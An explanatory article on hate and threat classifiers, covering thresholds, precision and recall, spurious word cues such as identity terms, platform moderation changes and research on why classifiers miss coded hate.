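# Word shortcuts in hate and threat classifiers, and the cases they miss

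## What hate and threat classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A hate or threat classifier is a program that estimates whether a text is hate speech, a threat or some other kind of abuse. Social media companies run classifiers over billions of posts, news sites over reader comments, and AI companies over what people type to chatbots and what the chatbots write back, because there is too much text for human moderators to read. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless text and sometimes miss abuse. Many of these errors occur because a classifier can react to particular words (the name of a religion, a slur, a verb like "kill") more than to what a sentence means. Abuse that avoids those words then has a good chance of being missed.

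### One comment, from text to decision

Suppose a reader leaves this comment under a local news story: "Three Syrian families on our street now, so my daughter stays indoors." The site's software sends the text to a model, which returns a score, say 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nothing has happened to the comment yet. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people, send it to a human reviewer, or do nothing.

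That separate system needs a threshold, a score above which it acts, and often has two. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Meta said that its systems may remove a post automatically when a violation is near-certain, and that less certain cases go to reviewers, ranked by how severe the harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. With invented thresholds of 0.95 for removal and 0.60 for review, the comment about the Syrian families, at 0.41, reaches neither. It stays up, no moderator looks at it, and nobody at the company learns of the mistake unless another reader reports the comment.

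### Where the score comes from

Most classifiers of the past decade are models trained on labelled posts. People mark thousands of texts as hateful or not, and training adjusts the model until its scores match those labels. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe one that OpenAI built to screen the traffic of its language models, with separate scores for hate, violence, harassment and other categories. Their main difficulty was that some kinds of harmful text were rare. Only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled contained hateful threats, so labelling prompts at random would have found almost none. They therefore gave the labellers three sets of texts: a random sample, texts that the current model scored high, and texts that it scored close to 0.5. This raised the yield of rare cases by up to 22 times, but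 a threat that the model confidently scores as harmless can reach the labellers only through the random sample.

Perspective API is also a trained classifier, but it runs as a scoring service on the servers of its owner, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Customers send in text and get back scores for toxicity, threat, insult, identity attack and a few other attributes. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such comments are toxic or that 70% of readers would call them toxic. Researchers chose cut-offs such as 0.7 study by study and often did not report them. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a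 well-known set of prompts with a later version in 2023, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

The newest approach is to give the written policy and the post to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. Some LLMs, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are built only for this job. A moderator can change the rule by editing a paragraph instead of paying for thousands of new labels. Hartmann and colleagues count that as an improvement, but they note that whoever writes the prompt now sets the definition of hate, and that people track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions.

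### Hate, toxicity and threat

These are different things, and a text can be any one of them alone.

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at a person for belonging to one. Datasets and platforms define it differently. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy defines it as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, over characteristics such as race, religion, caste, disability or sexual orientation. The policy includes calls for segregation, so "Roma children would be happier in a school of their own" is hate speech under it, even though the sentence contains no insult or threat.

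Toxicity is a broader category than hate or threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. "You're an idiot and your recipe is garbage" qualifies, although it mentions no protected group and makes no threat. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's public definition requires both rudeness and the driving-out effect, while its instructions to labellers accepted either. Under those instructions, the polite sentence about Roma children could also count as toxic, because it might well drive Roma parents out of the discussion.

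A threat conveys an intent to do harm. "If you testify on Monday, I will shoot you" is an explicit threat but contains no hate, and the OpenAI scheme likewise classifies "I will kill you" as violence. An implicit threat leaves the listener to infer the harm, as in "Your daughter walks home alone on Tuesdays, doesn't she?" Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy covers such threats as "coded statements", but the company removes them only when there is both a threat signal and a signal from the context. A classifier that is given only a single sentence will seldom have that context.

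Some apparent errors therefore come from mismatched definitions. A low toxicity score for the sentence about Roma schools may be correct as a measure of toxicity, but it is still a miss for anyone using the tool to find hate, as many researchers have done.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a site receives 10,000 posts in a day, 200 of them hateful. This 2% rate is realistic, since *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) puts harmful content at no more than 3% of tweets. The site scores every post with the same classifier and tries two thresholds.

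| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Hateful and passed (false negatives, or misses) | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless and flagged (false positives, or false alarms) | 240 | 25 |
| Harmless and passed | 9,560 | 9,775 |
| Precision | 40% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, which is 160 of 400 at the lower threshold and 100 of 125 at the higher. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, which is 160 of 200 at the lower threshold and 100 of 200 at the higher. The false-negative rate is the share of hateful posts that the classifier misses, or one minus recall.

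Every post that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.5, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 can only remove posts from the flagged set. False alarms therefore fall or stay the same, and misses rise or stay the same. A site needs a better classifier to reduce both.

The higher threshold lets through two and a half times as much hate but scores better on three summary measures, so anyone concerned about misses has to look at recall. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, rises from 97.2% in the left column to 98.8% in the right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 98%. F1, which combines precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), rises from 0.53 to 0.62. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones, rises from 0.76 to 0.80.

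Platforms mostly publish precision rather than recall. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision across all its rules at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is a mistake. The overview gives no figure for recall, which can't be calculated from the same data. As Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, reviewers estimate precision by checking samples of posts the company has already acted on, and these don't include the posts it missed. For hateful conduct, Meta also reports a "proactive rate", the share of posts acted on that Meta found before a user reported them. This is easy to mistake for recall, but it doesn't count hateful posts that neither Meta nor any user caught.

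The closest thing to a public count of misses is prevalence, an estimate from samples of how much of what people view breaks the rules. The estimate depends on who or what labels the samples, and Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is starting to use AI for this measurement as well as for enforcement. If the two models miss the same kinds of hate, that hate will be neither removed nor counted.

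In early 2025 Meta deliberately shifted the trade-off toward fewer wrongful removals by scaling back automatic enforcement outside the most severe categories. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, the company halved the amount of content its systems removed automatically, and hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. The count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026). We would expect a rise from the table, but its size is weaker evidence about thresholds. Meta loosened its written rules on hate at the same time (for instance, it dropped the ban on describing women as household objects), and people may simply have posted more abuse.

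### Who relies on classifiers in late 2026

Perspective API is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers customers no help in moving to another service. Its customers have included the New York Times and Vox Media, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study it. AI developers have also used it to remove toxic text from training data and to grade their models' output. Users on the support forum for Discourse, a program for running online communities, are advising one another to switch to general-purpose LLMs.

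The big platforms are moving in the same direction. TikTok plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, as it adopts new technology, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Meta is making the largest change. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, deploying each one only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on LLMs. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that LLMs have already replaced half of all requests for human review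 at Meta, and that the company wants AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Meta backed the announcement with test results, but none concerned hate speech or threats. It reported detecting 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, finding twice as much sexual solicitation, and receiving far fewer user reports of fake celebrities.

In November employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They described teams at half or two-thirds of their former size and AI systems that wrongly take down posts and handle nuance badly, especially in languages other than English (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta denied that the system was dysfunctional and told the newspaper that in the latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations.

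Those two figures are hard to use without a baseline. If human reviewers catch 500 of every 1,000 violations, a system that finds 10% more catches 550 and misses 450. Meta gave no baseline and no breakdown by rule, so the gain could be entirely in scams and nudity. The employees' complaints are mostly about false alarms, which is to be expected whether or not misses had grown, because authors appeal wrongful removals, while a missed post leaves no such appeal in the company's queue. There is little outside evidence to settle the matter. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has had confidential early access to the new system, but its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) is a call for evidence on questions including how LLM moderation compares with older classifiers and human review. The Board does list sarcasm, humour and coded language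 among the known weaknesses of LLMs.

### Cues and shortcuts

Coded language is hard for a classifier that leans on words. Set the comment about the Syrian families beside a friendlier one:

- "Three Syrian families on our street now, so my daughter has someone to play with."
- "Three Syrian families on our street now, so my daughter stays indoors."

Both comments name a group, and neither contains a slur, an insult or a violent verb. A person can immediately tell that only the comment about staying indoors is hostile, because of what it implies about Syrians.

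A cue is any surface feature of a text that raises or lowers the score, and "Syrian" may well be one. If most of the training posts that mentioned Syrians were abusive, the word often appeared with the label "hateful". This is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere because the word is not part of what makes a text hateful. A trained model that relies on such a correlation has a shortcut.

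A classifier that relied only on such words would give the two comments nearly the same score. If both score 0.41, no threshold gets both right. A threshold of 0.5 passes both and misses the hateful one, while a threshold of 0.3 flags both and raises a false alarm on the harmless one. The trade-off in the table depends on hateful posts mostly scoring higher than harmless ones, and a shortcut makes that less reliable.

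Real systems have shown this pattern. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Markov and colleagues report that early versions of OpenAI's classifier were highly confident that the two words "black women." were hateful. The reverse error occurs when the expected word is absent or in an unfamiliar form. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective API scored an English insult at 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi at 0.10.

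## How ordinary words come to signal hate in training

Classifiers learn from labelled posts to associate words like "gay" and "football" with hate. The problem often begins before labelling, when researchers decide which posts to collect.

### Searching for hate

Abuse is so rare that random sampling is an inefficient way to find it. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites a range of 0.1% to 3% of tweets, so a team that wants 3,000 abusive tweets would have to label between 100,000 and 3 million random ones. Many teams instead look where abuse is more likely, by searching for keywords, picking pages on heated topics, or collecting posts by particular authors. None of the six popular datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared was a pure random sample.

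The most widely used of the six was a set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Their keyword search found many arguments about whether women should commentate on football, and many of those tweets were sexist. It missed most ordinary football tweets, such as scores, transfers and complaints about the referee, so "football", "sport", "announcer" and "commentator" appeared in the dataset almost only in tweets labelled abusive.

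Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were abusive.

One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the same dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier can score well on such data by recognising one person's favourite subjects and phrases. In another of the six datasets, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words, because antisemites claim that Jews control the American media. In a third, gathered from Facebook pages on selected topics, common Arabic first names were associated with abuse.

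The usual test does not expose this, because the held-out tweets come from the same search as the training tweets. When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words, such as "announcer" and "sport", from the Waseem and Hovy data, F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Some of the original score had come from recognising tweets about football. It had looked like skill at recognising veiled sexism because fewer than half of the abusive tweets in that dataset contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms.

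Ordinary words can also come to signal hate when the training data wasn't collected by keyword search. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the high toxicity score for "I am a gay man" to a training set of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Wiegand and colleagues class a larger version of this collection as close to random, because it combines a random sample with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked over personal attacks. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall, because people used it as an insult and few editors had another reason to use it. About 9.6% of comments in the test set were toxic. If the training set was similar, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the average.

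### What training does with a lopsided count

During training, a program repeatedly scores some labelled texts, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts each of the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Any feature that helps predict the label gets weight, whether or not it has anything to do with hate.

The smallest possible model shows the effect. Let it look only at whether a comment contains "gay":

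score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

Here x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, b is a baseline and w is the weight of the word. With the Wikipedia figures, the loss is lowest at about b = −2.27 and w = 2.58. A comment without the word then scores 0.09 and a comment with it scores 0.58, which are the shares of toxic comments in the two groups. "I am a gay man" and a homophobic insult containing the word both score 0.58, so the model flags both at a threshold of 0.5.

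Real classifiers process the whole comment and could learn to tell the two apart. Dixon and colleagues say their neural network was able to do this, but that with too little data, no error signal forced it to. The published percentages imply only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay" in the whole collection, so mistakes on them added little to the total loss. The corrections also shrink as a score approaches its label, so once "football" has pushed the score of a sexist tweet close to 1, little error is left from which the model could learn to recognize sexism.

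### Ranking words by their tie to a label

Researchers who want to find such words before training often use pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(t, c) = log [ p(t, c) / ( p(t) × p(c) ) ]

In this formula p(t, c) is the share of texts that contain word t and carry label c, p(t) is the share that contain the word, and p(c) is the share that carry the label. The ratio inside the brackets is also the word's frequency among texts with the label divided by its frequency among all texts. A PMI of zero means no tie, a positive value means the word favours the label, and a negative value means it favours the others. The frequencies that Dixon and colleagues published give these values, using natural logarithms:

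| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 1.79 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 1.61 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 1.39 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.69 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 0.15 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | −0.11 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | −0.41 |

"Homosexual" and "heterosexual" both name a sexual orientation, but their values have opposite signs. The values for the rarest terms are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

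PMI can be misleadingly high for rare words. A misspelling that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, gets a PMI of 2.34 on this data, well above the score for "gay". Researchers therefore set a minimum count or adjust the formula to favour common words.

Wiegand and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the words most strongly associated with abusive tweets in two Twitter datasets. In the dataset that started from a random sample, the top ten were swear words, slurs and "idiot". In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which was collected by keyword, the top ten began with "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

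### Four kinds of cue

"Idiot" and "announcer" can both rank high as cues for hate, but most people would object more to a classifier that used "announcer". Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, sorted high-ranking cues by two criteria. The first was whether the word could itself convey hate or usually belongs to hateful talk. They called words that met this criterion authentic and the rest spurious. The second was whether the word refers to a minority identity.

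The researchers chose four English datasets whose makers had avoided using keyword searches to collect posts. The posts came from Reddit, Twitter, the lightly moderated network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Two annotators with experience of hate speech work then judged the 200 highest-ranking tokens (words or pieces of words).

| | Refers to an identity | Does not |
|---|---|---|
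| Authentic | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "hate", "kill", "stupid", "disgusting" |
| Spurious | "muslim", "jews", "women", "gay" | "RT", "Trump", "people", "country" |

The mix differed by platform. On Gab the top ten included "jews", "islam" and "muslim", while Stormfront's list was mostly about race, with "black", "blacks" and "whites". Reddit's had "gay" and "women" alongside fragments of slurs. Twitter's had "idiot" and "hate", but also "Trump", "people" and "RT", the old marker of a retweet. A classifier trained on such data wrongly flagged the question "what have jews done to you?", and also a retweet that said only that its author was mad about something. So careful sampling removes the football problem but leaves whatever habits a platform has. (When Ramponi and Tonelli averaged the scores over all four platforms, "RT" dropped out of the top ten.)

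The four kinds extend a three-group scheme in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) that had no place for words like "RT". Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each group was associated with the toxic label in a large set of tweets. On a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one, swear words reached 0.67, slurs and similar terms 0.26, and neutral identity terms only 0.04. Fewer than one tweet in twenty contained a neutral identity term, and a rare word can't account for much of the variation in a whole dataset, but it can still determine a classifier's score for the tweets that contain it.

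### Seventeen out of twenty-one

Markov and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's moderation classifier could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate. The phrase appeared in 21 training texts, of which 17 were undesired and 4 were safe, including "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail." The developers suggest that this imbalance may have caused the error.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test for such counts:

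z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The observed share is p̂, the expected share is p₀, and n is the number of texts containing the word or phrase. Here p̂ is 17/21, or 0.81. If we expect half of the texts to be undesired, z is about 2.8. Chance alone would produce 17 or more undesired texts about once in 280 tries, so the phrase looks biased.

But the 21 texts came from a collection of sentences that Röttger and colleagues had written to test hate speech classifiers, which may well be mostly hateful. If 70% of the collection was hateful, z falls to 1.1 and chance would produce 17 or more hateful texts about one time in five, so the phrase would not stand out from the rest of the collection. If we instead compare the phrase with OpenAI's entire training set, and suppose that 10% of that set was hateful, z is 10.8.

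The 10% comparison best reflects the model's training, which combined all the sources. Texts containing "all immigrants" may have been no more hateful than the rest of their source, but the phrase marked a text as coming from that source. The same classifier also gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", which fits this reading. As Markov and colleagues say, this is probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic datasets of short tweets.

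The 21 sentences were hand-written and some resemble each other, so they are not independent draws, and z overstates the evidence. Testing thousands of words will also produce some high values by luck. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and corrected for this, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. At an expected share of one half, a phrase with 21 occurrences could not reach that threshold even if all 21 were hateful, while a word with 10,000 occurrences would reach it if 52.5% were hateful. Training involves no such test, so a model can learn a shortcut from a handful of texts even when the phrase falls short of the threshold.

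### Should a single word ever count?

Gardner and colleagues chose an even split as the expected share because, they argue, no single word should carry information about the label in any task that requires real understanding of language. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "hardly" or be sarcastic, and so judges the whole sentence. A program that only has to sort film reviews can still benefit from the word, because people mostly write it in favourable ones. On this view, a model that relies on "amazing" has learned how often reviewers use the word, and every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

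Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the imbalance. Suppose a collector draws texts from a balanced supply but discards each harmless text containing a certain word with probability r. Of the remaining texts with that word, the expected share that are hateful is 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, the share is two thirds. To get 17 out of 21, the collector has to discard about three quarters of the harmless texts containing the word. Collecting ten times as many texts leaves the expected share unchanged and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

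Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, agrees that such correlations are everywhere but argues that they are not all alike. He uses a toy grammar that generates remarks like "the pizza was delicious". If 80% of the remarks about pizza are favourable, both "pizza" and "delicious" predict praise. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a favourable remark leaves it favourable, but changing "delicious" to "greasy" does not. The correlation between "pizza" and praise will fail when the classifier is applied to remarks by people who dislike pizza, while the one between "delicious" and praise will fail only if the word changes its meaning.

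The stricter standard requires every word in the toy grammar to be uninformative. Eisenstein also calculates that meeting it would require half of all praise to take a form like "wasn't disappointing". People don't write that way, so nearly every real dataset fails this standard. Even in a dataset that met it, swapping "delicious" for "greasy" would still flip the label. He concludes that word counts alone can't identify the harmful correlations, and that doing so requires knowledge of the subject.

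For hate speech, the swap test works well on some words. Replacing "football" with "tennis" in a sexist tweet leaves it just as sexist. The test is harder to apply to group names. Replacing "Muslims" with "Buddhists" in a hateful sentence leaves it hateful, so a classifier's output should not depend on which group is named. But replacing "Muslims" with "mosquitoes" means the sentence is no longer hate speech, which by definition targets a protected group. OpenAI's classifier had to learn this difference from pairs like "I hate black people!" and "I hate black cats!"

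*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from features that affect the label but don't determine it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Group names are of the second kind. Most hate speech contains one, but a group name alone never makes a sentence hateful. A classifier should therefore use group names only in combination with what the sentence says about the group. It shouldn't ignore them altogether, because the group being targeted is part of the definition of hate speech.

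### Checking that a model uses a cue

A word may appear mostly under one label in the training data without affecting the model's predictions. One way to check is to give the model only the word or phrase, as OpenAI did with "all immigrants." Gardner and colleagues did this systematically with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared single words strongly tied to a label with words weakly tied to it. On the larger of two datasets, the strongly tied words, which included "for" and "to", raised the model's confidence in the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the weakly tied words did. The test is easy to run, but one-word inputs are unlike the text the model will classify in use.

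In input reduction, Markov and colleagues took texts from their training data and deleted tokens one at a time until the model's score dropped below 0.8. On average, the texts shrank from 722 characters to 16, so a couple of words were enough to keep the score high. The developers checked these key tokens against other companies' classifiers and keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were unsafe.

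They read the other 3% themselves. Some texts had shrunk to irrelevant symbols such as a full stop. Others had hardly shrunk at all, which suggests the model had memorised them. A slur typed with spaces between its letters had shrunk to its last two letters.

OpenAI took the 97% as a sign that the model mostly relied on the right features, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The outside classifiers may have the same shortcuts, in which case they would also count a group name as hateful. The procedure would also reduce a news report that condemns a slur to the slur itself and count this as a success, even though the model was wrong to flag the report. It can't examine hateful texts that the model missed, because it only works on texts with a high score.

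The most thorough check so far is more recent. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated system that finds candidate cues and then tests whether a model depends on them. They applied it to CivilComments, a large collection of reader comments labelled for toxicity, and to two standard language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained on it. UNMASK works as follows:

1. An LLM reads sample comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. One pattern might be "contains any of these religious words". This produced 1,695 candidates.
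2. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that go with a label in one half of the data and again in the other. It then selects the top ten.
3. It looks at comments where the cue is present but the label disagrees, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. A model that relies on the cue will call these toxic more often than comments without it.
4. An LLM rewrites comments to remove the cue and keep the meaning, and a different LLM checks the result. The system then measures how far the model's toxicity score falls.

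All ten patterns passed on both models. Some of the average falls for BERT were:

| Cue removed | Fall in toxicity score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 |
| Religious words | 43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

These figures are upper limits. If a comment contained several of the cues, the LLM normally removed them together, so each cue's figure included the whole fall. When the system removed one cue at a time, interjections no longer had a reliable effect on BERT. An edit may also change more than the cue it targets.

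Even so, the causal test was useful on the sentence-pair task, where it separated cues that the word counts had grouped together. The test found that, of ten patterns tied to a label in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. It found that neither model relied on the pattern with the strongest tie, which a ranking by PMI would have put first.

PMI also did badly on CivilComments. Its top ten words were all insults, and none was an identity term. Insults are so strongly tied to toxicity that they fill the top of any ranking, while a weaker but dangerous cue like "muslim" appears further down. UNMASK recovered terms for six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female".

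### Whether "idiot" is a shortcut

By UNMASK's measure, the use of words like "idiot" and "stupid" is the biggest shortcut in CivilComments, but Ramponi and Tonelli classify those words as authentic cues.

There is a strong case for treating insults as legitimate signals, and Ravuru and Srivastava make the same argument about film reviews. When they ran UNMASK on reviews, words like "terrible" and "superb" passed the statistical filter, but removing them changed the model's score by less than one point on average, so the system reported no shortcuts. They write that they expected this because sentiment words are what the task measures. The same reasoning applies to CivilComments, which measures rudeness, because calling someone an idiot is rude. The large fall in score when insults were removed may also be legitimate, since it is hard to take "idiot" out of an insult and keep the insult.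 If the edit made a comment politer, a lower score was correct.

Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary test tweets fell from 94.2% to 89.7% when a model was trained to rely less on swear words. The drop shows that swear words are useful for classifying that data, but it can't show that they are legitimate evidence for a label, because the test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets. In the Waseem and Hovy data, training a model to rely less on "football" would also have lowered its accuracy.

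Other researchers have tried to settle such cases by rule. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) call a word genuine if one would expect it to help decide the label, all else being equal. They had two people judge each word, who agreed 96% of the time and disagreed mostly over slang. They also paired each sentence containing the word with a very similar one that had a different word in its place. If the labels of such pairs usually differ, the word is probably genuine. Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators, who also had to sort word fragments and identity terms, agreed less. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 before discussion and 0.83 after, and some differences of interpretation remained.

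Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, rely on other datasets instead of human judgement. They measure how important a pattern is to a model trained on one dataset, then subtract its average importance to models trained on each of nine datasets. A large difference indicates that the pattern is a quirk of its dataset. This method would quickly expose "football", but it would tend to miss a bias that all nine datasets share. Zhang and colleagues found that neutral identity words were associated with hate in almost all of them, and they had to treat those words separately using prior knowledge, as Eisenstein's argument would predict.

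Much of the disagreement over "idiot" disappears once it is clear whether the label means toxicity or hate speech, because the word is good evidence of toxicity but poor evidence of hate speech. If a developer trains a model on toxicity labels and then uses it to find hate speech, a reasonable cue becomes a shortcut, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

### Sentence patterns

Shortcuts can also be phrases. Zhang and colleagues found neutral phrases such as "Trump is" and "The wall is" that were associated with hate in particular datasets, because people on political forums used them to begin angry posts. These patterns varied more between datasets than identity words did.

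Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, asked whether a sentence's form can reveal its label. They used a dataset of hate without slurs, built by searching Twitter for a group name followed by a negative verb, as in "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" or "Muslims bungle everything they attempt". Nearly every text therefore had the same structure. They trained three simple classifiers on this data and tested them on tweets with more varied sentences. Macro-F1 fell by 15 to 21 points, in one case from 74 to 53.

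The varied tweets also attacked groups that the training data didn't cover, which could have explained the fall in scores. Parent and colleagues repeated the test using only hateful tweets about the original groups. The best classifier then reached 65, well short of the 74 it had scored on its own data, and the weakest barely improved. Adding some of the varied tweets to the training set recovered most or all of the loss, so those tweets were not simply harder to classify.

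Parent and colleagues conclude that the search pattern had biased the dataset. It probably had, but the experiment doesn't show that grammar was the cause. As they acknowledge, different people had labelled the two datasets, perhaps with different ideas of hate. The vocabulary also changed. A search for negative verbs fills a dataset with words like "bungle" and "fabricate", and the classifiers may have learned those verbs, since simple classifiers of this kind usually work from word counts, which contain almost no grammar. To isolate the effect of sentence structure, someone would have to rewrite the same remarks in a different form with the same key words and see whether the scores change.

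## Why reliance on words leads to missed hate

The best-documented harm of identity-term shortcuts is false alarms on harmless posts such as "I am a gay man". It isn't obvious why relying on group names, which makes a classifier flag too much, would also make it miss hate.

The one-word model from the previous section scored comments containing "gay" at 0.58 and all others at 0.09. When it learned to associate the word with abuse, it also learned to associate the word's absence with harmless text. The low score does as much damage as the high one, because a homophobic comment such as "Two dads at the school gate again, so keep your boys close" gets 0.09, the same as a comment about parking.

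### Four routes to a miss

- The expected word is absent, as in the comment about the two dads.
- The target is a group that the training data rarely showed under attack. A classifier trained mostly on abuse of Muslims and Black people may pass "Never leave a Kashubian alone with your wallet", because the name of this small Polish minority carries no weight and the rest of the sentence is ordinary.
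- Polite or positive words hold the score down. "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult built around a compliment.
- The operator raises the threshold. Suppose a site using the one-word model gets complaints about comments like "I am a gay man" and moves its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The complaints stop, but the site also stops flagging homophobic insults that contain the word, since they had the same score of 0.58.

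### How the mix of posts sets recall

A simple formula shows how much recall depends on vocabulary. Let q be the share of hateful posts that contain the cue. The classifier catches a share r1 of the hateful posts with the cue and a share r0 of those without it. Out of H hateful posts, it therefore flags q·H·r1 of the first kind and (1 − q)·H·r0 of the other. Adding these and dividing by H gives

recall = q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0

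For illustration, a classifier might catch 95% of hateful posts that contain the cue (r1 = 0.95) and 40% of those that don't (r0 = 0.40). If 800 of 1,000 hateful posts contain the cue, it catches 760 of them and 80 of the other 200, so recall is 0.84. If only 300 contain it, the same model at the same threshold catches 285 of them and 280 of the other 700, so recall falls to 0.565.

The loss equals the change in q multiplied by the gap between r1 and r0, here 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. If there were no gap, a change in people's vocabulary would cause no loss. A classifier with a wide gap can still score very well on a test set full of slurs.

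The formula leaves out false alarms and treats the cue as either present or absent, although real posts contain several cues of different strengths. It also holds r1 and r0 fixed, but a new threshold, platform or target group would probably change both. A gap between r1 and r0 doesn't prove that the word causes the difference, because posts without the word may be harder to judge for other reasons.

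### When the expected word is absent

In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) measured q in three Twitter datasets. They counted a post as containing a keyword if it had any of 1,532 slurs or 298 swear words from two online lists. The last column below shows the formula's result for their shares, with the same invented recalls of 0.95 and 0.40.

| Dataset and how its makers found posts | Abusive posts | Share with a keyword (q) | Recall at the invented rates |
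|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval: mostly searches for phrases such as "you are" and "gun control" | 2,927 | 26% | 0.54 |
| Founta: a random sample, boosted by keywords and negative tone | 4,965 | 54% | 0.70 |
| Davidson: searches for slurs | 1,430 | 98% | 0.94 |

They then trained BERT on each dataset to classify posts as abusive (which included hate speech), merely offensive or normal, and compared its errors on posts with and without keywords. On all three datasets, the model tended to label posts without a keyword as normal, whatever their true label. It also flagged harmless posts because they contained a slur or swear word. These false alarms get more attention, but in this test they occurred at a lower rate than misses of abuse that contained no such word.

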